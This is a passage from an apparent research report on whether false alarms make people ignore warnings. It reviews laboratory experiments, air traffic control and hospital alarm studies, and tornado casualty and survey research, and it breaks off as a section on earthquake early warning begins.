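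The best-known early work is *Cry Wolf* (1984) by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. The experiments mainly measured fear, through signs such as heart rate, and the second threat tended to frighten people less than the first. Someone who is less afraid of a siren may still walk to the shelter, so later experimenters measured what people did.

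### Probability matching

In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. Only about 10% answered every alarm or none, according to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014).

Matching is right less often than the simple rule of answering every alarm when most are true and none when most are false. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time, counting both the true alarms they answer (0.75 × 0.75) and the false ones they ignore (0.25 × 0.25). If only 25% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them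 all is right 75% of the time, and someone who matches is again right 62.5% of the time.

This comparison treats the two errors as equally bad. If a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, the figure implied by the tornado example, the best policy is to act whenever the chance of the event is above one in eight. About 26% of tornado warnings in that example come true, so people should act on every one. A town of matchers would act on only 26% of warnings, and would be unprotected in 74% of the tornadoes that forecasters had correctly warned of. (A single household might weigh the costs differently, since most homes in a warned area escape damage even when the warning is right.)

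Perfect matchers would respond to warnings in exact proportion to the share that come true. As calculated earlier, that drop in response would be just short of what is needed to justify a higher threshold for tornado warnings.

### When ignoring alarms pays

Manzey and colleagues put 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute went through a quality check, and a red light marked the ones that the alarm system classified as faulty. The students could send a container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. In all five groups, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the base rate of faults differed between groups, from 5% to 81%, so 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a student's alarms were true. The students learned these figures from a practice round and then from a table.

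By the second round, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all of theirs. In the groups with less reliable alarms, the average response rate was close to the share of true alarms, which looks like matching. But individual students varied widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Averages from public surveys can mislead in the same way. If response to sirens falls by ten percentage points, everyone may have become slightly less responsive, or one person in ten may have stopped responding.

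The students who ignored their alarms were following a good strategy for earning points. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. When 30% of alarms were true, answering one lost 0.8 points on average and ignoring it gained 0.8. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, and the groups with the least reliable alarms completed more of it. The experiment therefore shows that people ignore alarms when answering them loses them more than it gains, but not that false alarms make people reckless. Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour rational in this setting, though not from the standpoint of safety.

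### Letting people check

In a second experiment, 80 students did the same job but could also call up an image of the container that always showed whether the alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do arithmetic.

Non-response almost disappeared. Of the 32 students in the 10% and 30% groups, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second round, and none ignored 90%. Students checked nearly all of their alarms, even in the group where nine out of ten were false. Checking took time, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. But it also led to very good decisions. Students in the 10% group made the right choice on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the 90% group, where many acted without checking.

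The students in the 90% group accepted a 10% chance of acting needlessly. Those in the 10% group could have ignored every alarm with the same chance of being wrong, but they checked instead, although either error lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse, or that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for following a false alarm than for ignoring a real one.

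Two further experiments, with 60 students each, made checking harder. In the first, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, and only three students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The second used the short check but added a third job, opening and closing valves to replace coolant, which had a much larger effect. Students in the 10% group ignored most of their alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. In the 30% group, checking was still the most common response.

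The last result helps to distinguish the effects of disbelief from those of overload. Alarms in the 10% group were equally unreliable in the second and fourth experiments, so the students had the same reason to doubt them in both. They checked the alarms when they had time and ignored them when they were busy.

### Compliance and reliance

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent. He argued that false alarms mainly damage compliance and misses mainly damage reliance, because people learn how much to trust an alarm, or its absence, from what has followed it before.

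The chemical plant experiments mostly support this. In the first one, students in the 10%, 30% and 50% groups nearly always trusted the green light, however many false alarms they had seen. Their green light was right at least 86% of the time. In the 90% group it was right only 41% of the time, and two of the ten students treated almost every green light as an alarm. Students who could check the green light were more sensitive to misses. When its accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, they went from checking almost none of the green lights to checking about 40%.

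Some other experiments, including one by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), found that false alarms also damage reliance. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to settle the question.

### Salting the roads

The distinction matters for thresholds because a higher threshold replaces false alarms with misses. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how this change affects people's decisions. Students at the University of Washington managed a town's road maintenance over 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Each night participants saw a temperature forecast and, except in a control group, a computer's advice on whether to salt.

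The groups differed in the threshold at which the computer advised salting. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the dissertation on which the article is based, gives the full figures. The table covers the groups that received advice without probabilities.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | False alarm ratio | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
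|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | 2.29 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | 2.42 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 2.69 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | 2.57 | 0.99 |

The compliance score compares how often participants' decisions matched the advice with how often the control group's decisions would have matched it by chance. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

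False alarms reduced trust only moderately. Across all the groups that received advice, trust was about 0.4 points higher at the 40% threshold than at the 10% threshold, or a little less than half a standard deviation. Decisions improved as the threshold rose from 10% to 30% and then stopped improving.

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, the remedy Roulston and Smith proposed, had no statistically detectable effect on trust, compliance or decisions. It lowered the false alarm ratio by only four points, and people are unlikely to notice such a small difference from a few dozen pieces of advice. The fall in the false alarm ratio for American tornado warnings after 2012 was probably about as small, and residents had far fewer warnings to judge it by.

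At the 40% threshold the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and the compliance score fell to about 1. LeClerc suggests that the misses were beginning to do harm. The score appears to count advice not to salt the roads as well as advice to salt them, so it combines compliance with reliance. Participants may have still trusted the computer when it advised salting but no longer trusted it when it advised against salting.

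Telling people the probability of freezing had a larger effect than changing the threshold by any amount tested. At the 20% threshold, giving the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and lowered the expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991. The lowest possible expected cost was $920.

False alarms were not the only reason participants ignored the advice. In an earlier version of the task, they followed it for only three nights on average, which is hardly long enough to learn a false alarm ratio. LeClerc also found that people tended to risk a large loss to avoid a certain small one, so some of them would presumably have skipped the salt even if the computer's advice had always been right.

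### Ten seasons of forecasts

A much larger experiment found smaller changes in behaviour. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports on 2,000 people in the United Kingdom who played ten "seasons" online. In each season, players had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme. They saw a forecast probability, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated how much they would pay for full protection.

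For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate probabilities, a second received forecasts prone to false alarms, and a third received forecasts prone to misses. About 25% of the warnings in the first group were false alarms, because an event accurately forecast at 70% still doesn't happen three times in ten. In the second group, about 58% were false alarms. In the tenth season everyone received accurate forecasts, so any difference in what participants offered came from past experience.

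| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 349 | 202 |

The false alarms lowered the offers players made after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%, and left offers without a warning unchanged, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Misses raised offers with or without a warning. Players had no competing task, so the weaker response to warnings must reflect disbelief rather than overload.

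However, players in the false-alarm group disbelieved the warnings much less than the record justified. A player who cared only about average winnings and judged warnings only by how often they had come true would have offered about 373 points in the accurate group and 211 in the false-alarm group, a difference of 162 points. The actual difference was less than a sixth of that. Players could also use the stated probability, which affected their offers far more than past errors did.

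An 8% drop is also much smaller than the effect needed to justify a higher tornado threshold. In the earlier example, each percentage point cut from the false alarm ratio had to raise the response by about 4% of its starting level. Here, a 32-point difference in the ratio changed offers by 8%, or about 0.25% per point. Offers in a game are not the same as people taking shelter, but this effect is less than a tenth of the one required.

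Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also found that false alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offers about as much as false alarms in the last three, while the effect of misses faded. This suggests that people who stop believing warnings are slow to believe them again. But the game lasted only about ten minutes, so it can't show whether a false alarm still matters years later.

### Air traffic controllers

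Unlike students and online volunteers, air traffic controllers are trained in the systems they are judging, and they receive many false alerts. A computer gives the controller a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 of these alerts using records of the aircraft's tracks. Overall, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

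Controllers at centres with more false alerts appropriately left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or answered them more slowly. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Like the students who could check their alarms, controllers can check an alert by looking at the aircraft on radar. They complied less with alerts about conflicts that were harder to picture from the display, which is consistent with their relying on such checks.

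The comparison covered only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about worse systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, a 2024 study of West African airspace, classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, so a controller could have ignored every alert and almost never been wrong. The false alerts were partly due to misaligned data on aircraft positions.

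In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were unnecessary in American centres that handle aircraft between airports. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so they might have counted an alert as a nuisance when a controller had wrongly ignored a real danger.

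### Hospital alarms

Hospital staff are the usual example of people worn down by alarms, but fairly few studies have measured this directly. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that researchers mostly used questionnaires, with only six studies observing behaviour or measuring alarms directly. It also found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Some researchers blame false alarms and others the sheer number of alarms, so the term covers both the cry-wolf effect and what this report calls warning fatigue.

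Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) placed cameras in the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch intensive care unit for their study, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*. The monitors produced 5,967 critical alarms in 2,369 hours, about 2.5 an hour. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

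General disbelief is a poor explanation for this, because most of the nurses considered critical alarms clinically relevant. Many of the alarms ended before anyone could have reached the room. Alarms for low blood oxygen, the most common kind, typically lasted ten seconds, while nurses who came within the 90 seconds typically took 55. Nurses also received the alarms on handheld devices and looked for more information before deciding whether to go. They were more likely to respond to longer alarms, and they responded faster for infants in unstable condition.

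At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients. HealthDay reports that almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, but only 50 were critical. Nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average, while half of all alarms took them at least 10.4 minutes. The delays endangered no patients, and Bonafide said the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. An average response time across all alarms would have made their performance look much worse than it was.

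Since nearly all of those alarms were valid, disbelief in the monitors can't explain most of the delay. Some of it came from nurses sensibly choosing which alarms to answer first, and some probably came from tiredness. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times grew by 15% with each hour of a shift. Nurses' growing fatigue probably explains this increase, since a monitor's false alarm ratio doesn't rise during a shift.

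People who respond selectively to alarms can still make mistakes. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study of intensive care nurses, one nurse described silencing a repeated alarm without checking the patient. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm was off. The patient survived but recovered less well than the staff had hoped. A hundred patients are too few to show how often something like this happens.

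### From quick games to rare disasters

The experiments differ from real tornado and missile alerts in ways that bias the results in opposite directions. One difference is that players in the salting task made 60 decisions in one sitting and saw the result each time, while residents may hear only a few warnings a year and no official channel tells them which were false. Residents therefore have less chance to learn that a system is unreliable, so the experiments may exaggerate how quickly false alarms reduce belief in warnings.

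Low stakes probably have the same effect. The students at the chemical plant could earn at most €8 to €15 beyond their basic pay, and a miss cost them no more than a false alarm. People who might die if they ignore a true warning have a much better reason to put up with false ones. The students tended to check even very unreliable alarms, which suggests people lean towards avoiding misses when nothing serious is at stake.

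Responding to an alarm in the laboratory took only a click, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this ease may have inflated compliance with their more reliable alarms. Leaving home before a hurricane can mean lost wages and a night in a shelter, so someone who has done it needlessly has a stronger reason to stay home next time.

Checking is also harder outside the laboratory. The students' image was always right and took seconds to read. A family that looks outside for a tornado uses up some of its lead time and may see only rain or darkness. People can't check a hurricane warning by looking outside when the storm is still two days away.

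The hospital findings are the hardest to apply to rare disasters. Nurses in the Dutch unit worked with monitors that produced about 60 critical alarms per infant per day, and no town sounds its sirens nearly that often. Residents who ignore a warning that comes twice a year are unlikely to be worn out by the number of warnings. It is more plausible that they don't believe the warning, find responding burdensome, or want to check first.

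## Do people exposed to more false tornado warnings take shelter less often?

Field studies of American tornadoes have had mixed results. Tornadoes kill and injure somewhat more people in places with higher false alarm ratios, and one survey found that people in such places took less protective action, but a larger survey found no difference. Even where studies found an effect, their estimates were well below what would justify a higher threshold for warnings.

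### Deaths and injuries

If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, a tornado of a given strength should hurt more people where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used a count regression, which multiplies a baseline number of expected deaths by a factor for each characteristic of a tornado and its surroundings.

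In *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, a talk on the pair's research, Simmons lists the characteristics they adjusted for, including the tornado's strength, path length, time of day, month and day of the week. The regression also adjusts for the wealth and population of the counties in the path, whether a warning was in effect, and its lead time. The false alarm effect is the difference in casualties still associated with the local false alarm ratio after these adjustments.

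Where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The ranges reflect the several ways Simmons and Sutter defined the local ratio, using different areas and periods. The effect was statistically significant under every definition. In the talk, from around 2010, Simmons gives smaller figures of 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries.

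Other researchers found a similar pattern in partly different data. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, wanted to know what better radar would be worth, so they had to estimate how casualties depend on warnings. Using tornadoes from 1998 to 2017, they arrived at this equation:

ln(expected casualties) = 0.296 × ln(population in the path) + 6.29 × ln(energy of the wind per unit of area) + 1.48 × share of people in mobile homes + 0.579 × false alarm ratio − 0.815 × warning + a constant

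The "warning" term is 1 if the tornado had a warning and 0 if it didn't, and the false alarm ratio runs from 0 to 1. Raising the ratio by 0.1 multiplies expected casualties by e^0.0579, an increase of about 6%. A warning cuts them by 55%. Cho and Kurdzo also ran the regression on only the tornadoes since October 2007, when forecasters were drawing much smaller warning areas, and the false alarm coefficient hardly changed (0.622).

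Both regressions compare places, and places with many false alarms may be dangerous for other reasons, most obviously their housing. Simmons reports that 43% of tornado deaths happen in mobile homes, which make up less than 8% of American housing, and that an increase of one standard deviation in mobile homes is associated with 36% more deaths. Both regressions adjust for mobile homes, but neither can adjust for everything that makes a house safe, such as a basement.

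Darkness is another possible confounder. The Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado describes tornadoes after dark as substantially more dangerous, partly because the warning process is slower. Unlike Simmons and Sutter, Cho and Kurdzo did not adjust for time of day, although they note that the false alarm ratio varies with it and with population density.

Sparsely populated areas may be harder to account for. Tornadoes there are more likely to go unseen, which inflates the false alarm ratio. These areas also tend to be further from a hospital, so injuries may be fatal more often. Casualties and the false alarm ratio would then rise together even if everyone obeyed every warning.

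Cho and Kurdzo's ratio also counts false alarms from long after a given tornado, which can't have influenced anyone in its path. It therefore describes the place more than the residents' earlier experience. Simmons and Sutter used recent local ratios, which are closer to measuring the experience that the cry-wolf effect depends on.

Deaths are also an erratic measure. Simmons counts 50,445 tornadoes between 1950 and 2007, of which 228 killed five or more people and accounted for 66% of all deaths. An estimate based on deaths therefore depends heavily on where those few tornadoes happened to strike. Cho and Kurdzo reduced this problem by combining deaths with injuries, but casualty counts don't measure whether people took shelter.

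### What households did after 17 storms

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues chose 17 recent storms and telephoned households in the affected counties within a few weeks of each storm to ask what people had done. They completed 804 interviews and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years, including the year of the storm.

Households in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Each extra percentage point lowered the odds of acting by about 2% (coefficient −0.020). If 60% of households act in a county with a ratio of 70%, about 55% would act in a county with a ratio of 80%.

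The false alarm ratio was more strongly related to sheltering than to other kinds of action. Compared with doing nothing, the coefficient was −0.049 for taking shelter and −0.027 for looking for more information or protecting property. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking the ratio to protective behaviour, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

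Other factors mattered more than the false alarm ratio. Having a family emergency plan was associated with as large a difference in action as a 38-point difference in the ratio, and having children at home with as large a difference as 44 points.

Only 11% of the households in the sample took part. The interviewers called each number at most four times, to finish before people forgot what they had done. They also called only landlines, and ended up with a group that was 66% female and 31% over 65. These problems make the survey a poor guide to how many Americans take shelter, but they affect the comparison between counties less. If people who had ignored the warning were reluctant to talk about it, the survey would overstate sheltering everywhere, but it would distort the effect of false alarms only if that reluctance varied with the county's false alarm ratio.

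The small number of storms is a bigger weakness. The 804 households shared at most 17 or so different false alarm ratios, so anything else that differed between the counties could have produced the result. The regression appears to treat each household as independent, which would make the estimate look more precise than it is. Many households also dropped out of the analysis, presumably because they had skipped a question, and the published fit statistics imply that only about 370 remained.

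The regression also did not adjust for the strength of the tornado or for whether the household had received a warning. Forecasters missed the Bronx tornado, so the 17 people interviewed there may have had no official warning. Two of the other storms were false alarms, and several produced violent tornadoes that people could presumably see or hear coming.

The ratio also includes the year of the storm, so some of its relationship with sheltering may come from the storm itself. A confirmed tornado slightly lowers the county's ratio and gives people a better reason to shelter, while a false alarm does the opposite. But in a county with only a handful of warnings in three years, a single storm could shift the ratio by many points.

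### What people mean by a false alarm

Trainor and colleagues asked people how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. Their answers were barely related to their county's actual ratio, and people who reported more false alarms were no less likely to act.

The interviewers had also asked people to describe a false alarm in their own words, and the answers help to explain this.

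| What people said a false alarm was | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning given without good cause, through error or even dishonesty | 35.2% |
| Didn't know, or gave no meaningful answer | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction of the warning system | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing as a false alarm | 2.3% |

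The Weather Service's definition is closest to the first answer, which fewer than half of people gave. Someone who trusts the forecasters and thinks a false alarm is a warning issued without good cause could truthfully report almost no false alarms in a county where no tornado follows 80% of warnings. The question about how often false alarms occur therefore measured something quite different from the official false alarm ratio.

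The false alarm ratio could affect people who don't believe there are many false alarms if they learn from experience without counting. A family that has gone down to the basement three times for nothing may be slower the fourth time, even if it would never call the earlier warnings false alarms. The family may also be tired of going to the basement, which would be warning fatigue. Or the ratio may have no effect, and some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

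### False alarms, misses and trust

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, matched a large regional survey with the Weather Service's archives of warnings and tornadoes. People's impressions of the warning system's accuracy depended partly on its actual record where they lived. Those who thought it inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning.

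In this account, errors include both missed tornadoes and false alarms, so raising the warning threshold could either increase or reduce trust.

The effect of false alarms on behaviour is also likely to shrink at each step between the two. The actual false alarm record explains only part of how accurate people believe warnings are, and those beliefs explain only part of their trust. Trust is only one influence on what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do in a storm. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, people who trusted local weather providers more were somewhat more likely to have acted, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

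Distrust may also be part of why people see warnings as inaccurate. Someone who trusts the local forecaster may forgive or forget a false alarm that a more suspicious neighbour remembers for years. If so, cutting false alarms would increase trust less than one would expect from the survey.

### No effect in the Southeast

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) looked for the effect in a much larger sample. A survey company recruited about 4,160 residents of 12 southeastern states for four online surveys in the summer of 2016. Roughly a quarter of them lived in mobile homes. Lim and colleagues used respondents' postcodes to find the false alarm ratio in their counties over the previous five years, and asked respondents what they had done after receiving a tornado alert.

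Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings issued for the county predicted whether people had acted. This is evidence against both the cry-wolf effect and simple warning fatigue. The average county had received about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in the five years.

As in Trainor and colleagues' survey, people underestimated the share of warnings that were false alarms. Their average estimate was 39%, while the actual average was about 87%, and the perceived and actual ratios were almost uncorrelated. People also seemed to regard false alarms and accuracy as separate matters, since those who reported many false alarms were no more likely to call the alerts inaccurate.

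People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action, which Lim and colleagues found puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who take shelter are more likely to notice and remember a false alarm than people who, for example, slept through the warning.

When asked how a false alarm would affect them, about 58% of people agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions. But 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings, and 55% that they would look for more information before deciding what to do. The 58% and 55% add up to about 113%, so at least 13% must have agreed that they would both listen more and look for more information. A person can take warnings seriously and still want to check them, as the students in the chemical plant experiment did. People also felt much more relief and gratitude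 after a false alarm than during a warning, while their anger hardly changed.

People who had not acted could choose more than one reason. The most common reason, with 1,341 responses, was that they didn't believe the storm was a threat, while 868 said previous experience indicated they weren't in danger and 459 didn't believe the alert was accurate. The answer about previous experience could include the cry-wolf effect, but it could equally describe people who had learned that storms usually pass to the north.

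Lindell and colleagues (2016) also found little sign of an effect. People with more experience of false alarms were slightly less likely to expect to shelter immediately, but the correlation was not statistically significant. However, a 2017 survey of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found that those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter.

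### Complacent, or with nowhere to go?

Interviews can show what people were thinking when they decided whether to shelter, which a regression can't. According to an account of interviews in Joplin on the weather blog of the Arkansas television station KATV (2012), many residents were desensitised by sirens they heard "all the time", even for dark clouds. One Joplin woman took shelter after a text message and then a phone call persuaded her that the threat was real. Paul and colleagues (2015), who studied the Joplin tornado, also linked frequent false alarms to slower responses.

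A later study, *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), found very little complacency. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors in the areas worst hit by two strong tornadoes, which struck Adel and Albany, Georgia, within 12 hours on 22 January 2017 and killed 16 people. All but one of those interviewed had followed the threat and tried to do something about it. One man had used a rangefinder to measure the distance from his house to the trees before choosing a room to shelter in.

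Repeated alarms did not stop people from acting. One woman in a mobile home in Albany spent the night getting in and out of a closet as her phone sounded one tornado alert after another. The next day she was cooking Sunday dinner when a television forecaster said the storm would hit Albany and told people in mobile homes to get to safety. She turned off the stove and left for a friend's brick house in another county.

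The one exception was a man who stayed in his recliner while his wife sheltered in the hallway. He said he had received many warnings and the tornadoes had always gone around. The Weather Service would have counted those warnings as correct if the tornadoes touched down inside the warned areas, so this may not be an example of the cry-wolf effect, although it sounds like one. Demuth and colleagues call it optimism bias, since he believed there would be a tornado but not that it would hit him.

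Many of the others had trouble finding anywhere safe to go. Eleven of the 16 deaths were in two mobile home parks without storm shelters. One couple could think of nowhere better to go than a Walmart some distance away. People with nowhere safe to go may stay home even when they fully believe a warning, and fewer false alarms would not help them. In the southeastern surveys, mobile home residents were as likely to have taken action as everyone else, so disbelief is a poor explanation for the high death rate in mobile homes.

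The interviews show how people make decisions much better than they show how common complacency is. They leave out anyone who died, and they took place after an unusually well-forecast outbreak that had been on the news for days. Demuth and colleagues also define complacency strictly, as deliberately ignoring a threat. Someone who checks the radar, puts on shoes and looks outside is not complacent by this definition, even though they have not yet taken shelter. The interviews also did not compare places with more and fewer false alarms, so they can't show whether false alarms made people slower to act.

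### Why do the surveys disagree?

Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both asked about real actions but got different results, as did Ripberger and colleagues and Lindell and colleagues, who both asked about intentions. So the disagreement isn't explained by the suggestion that people say one thing about a hypothetical warning and do another in a real storm.

A county's average false alarm rate may not match what individual residents have experienced. The average tornado warning since October 2007 has covered about 970 square kilometres, according to Cho and Kurdzo, so many warnings miss most of a large county. Some residents may also have moved there recently. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, which could help explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect. But Trainor and colleagues also used county averages, over a shorter period, and did find one.

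The southeastern false alarm ratios were also clustered near the top of the scale. For about 30% of the people surveyed, every tornado warning in their county had been false. Chance explains much of this. If each warning has an 88% chance of being false, about one in five counties with 12 or 13 warnings will have only false alarms. The forecasting in those counties is nearly the same as in counties where one or two warnings came true.

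Even so, the narrow range of false alarm ratios alone can't explain why the southeastern results differ from those of Trainor and colleagues, because the surveys contained enough variation to detect an effect as large as the one they reported. The standard deviation of the ratio was about 14 or 15 points, and the two regressions included roughly 1,330 and 1,190 people. If the earlier coefficient held in the Southeast, going from no false alarms to all false alarms would have lowered the log odds of acting by 2.0. The surveys' estimates were +0.57 and +0.29, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.48.

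The effect could still level off when most warnings are false. A person may respond less when the share of false warnings rises from 50% to 75%, but not notice a difference between 88% and 100%. Since most southeastern counties were near the top of the range, Lim and colleagues could have missed an effect that exists elsewhere. Nobody has tested this properly. Doing so would require a survey of many counties, some with low shares of false warnings and some with high shares.

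A lack of safe shelter can't explain much of the disagreement either, because people with nowhere to go could still take some of the steps that the surveys counted as action. The southeastern surveys counted collecting supplies, and Trainor and colleagues' broadest measure included looking for more information. A shortage of shelters matters more for the casualty studies, where it could raise deaths without changing how people respond.

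The choice of storms is a more promising explanation. Trainor and colleagues selected significant events, most of which produced tornadoes, and interviewed people within weeks. The southeastern surveys asked people to remember an earlier alert, which might have been minor, so their answers are probably less accurate. This again would tend to make an effect harder to detect. Phones had also changed between the surveys. By 2016 many people received tornado alerts on their phones and could check a radar map within seconds, so a high local rate of false alarms may have mattered less to them.

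On balance, the southeastern surveys are better evidence about the false-alarm ratio, because they cover many more counties, while Trainor and colleagues' study is better on behaviour. A small effect is compatible with most of the results and would also fit the casualty studies. If warnings protect people in proportion to how many respond, Cho and Kurdzo's 6% rise in casualties for each ten-point increase in the ratio implies that the response to a warning falls by about a twentieth. Trainor and colleagues' coefficient implies a fall of about a twelfth, from 60% to 55%.

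### Would fewer false alarms save lives?

Even a small effect can cause deaths. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the Alabama forecaster James Spann insists that a high false alarm ratio killed people in 2011, when almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham were false. Lim and colleagues report 252 deaths in Alabama on 27 April that year. If Cho and Kurdzo's coefficient is right and applies to deaths, a ratio of 80% rather than the national 75% would account for about seven of them. Spann may well be right, but by this estimate most of those people would have died even at the national ratio.

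In the earlier example, raising the threshold cut the ratio by five points, but the share of people responding had to grow by a factor of 1.21 to make up for the lost warnings. Trainor and colleagues' coefficient gives a rough idea of whether it would grow that much.

If 60% of people act on a warning, the odds of acting are 1.5. A five-point fall in the false-alarm ratio multiplies those odds by e^(0.020 × 5), or 1.105, and raises the share who act to about 62%. To break even, about 73% would have to act, which would require a coefficient nearly six times as large.

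This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that false alarms cause the difference between counties, and that people in one county would change their behaviour by the same amount if its ratio fell. It also counts any protective action as full protection. The factor of 1.21 depends on the example's assumed d′ and base rate as well. The starting figure of 60% matters less, because the coefficient can't raise the response by a factor of more than 1.105 from any starting figure.

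More generous assumptions narrow the gap without closing it. At the high end of the coefficient's published margin of error, the share who act rises to 64%. If sheltering is so burdensome that it prevents only ten times as much harm as it causes, the share needs to reach only 66%, but that is still more than the coefficient predicts. Using the larger coefficient for sheltering also narrows the gap. The correlations that Trainor and colleagues published imply that about 37% of people sheltered, 47% took some lesser action and 16% did nothing. From that starting point, a five-point fall in the ratio would raise sheltering to about 41%, but breaking even would take 45%.

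A separate calculation based on the casualty studies gives the same answer. In the example, the higher threshold reduces the share of tornadoes with a warning from 66% to 54%. If a warning cuts casualties by 55%, losing those warnings raises total casualties by about 10%. Cho and Kurdzo's coefficient implies that the five-point fall in the false alarm ratio then lowers casualties by about 3%, for a net increase of about 7%.

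That overstates the harm, since most of the lost warnings would be for weak tornadoes that hurt few people. For the strong tornadoes in the earlier example, detection falls only from 90% to 84%. Casualties would still rise, by about 3% or 4%. Simmons and Sutter, whose estimates of the false alarm effect are the largest, also concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. By contrast, on Cho and Kurdzo's figures, better radar would prevent about 3% of casualties for every five points it took off the false alarm ratio.

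## Why do many people tolerate false earthquake alerts?

In surveys and interviews in the United States, Mexico and Japan, most people say they want earthquake alerts even if some turn out to be false. Two likely reasons are that dropping under a desk takes only a few seconds and that most alerts seismologists class as false follow a real earthquake that was weaker than expected. Researchers know much less about whether people act on the next alert than about what they say in surveys.

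### A race against the shaking

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and warn people further away before the shaking reaches them. An earthquake sends out a fast P wave, which usually does little harm, and a slower S wave, which carries most of the strong shaking and travels at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Seismometers near the source pick up the P wave, and software uses the first few seconds of the signal to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, meaning its size at the source. A formula uses these to estimate the shaking at each place, and the system alerts every place where the estimate exceeds a threshold.

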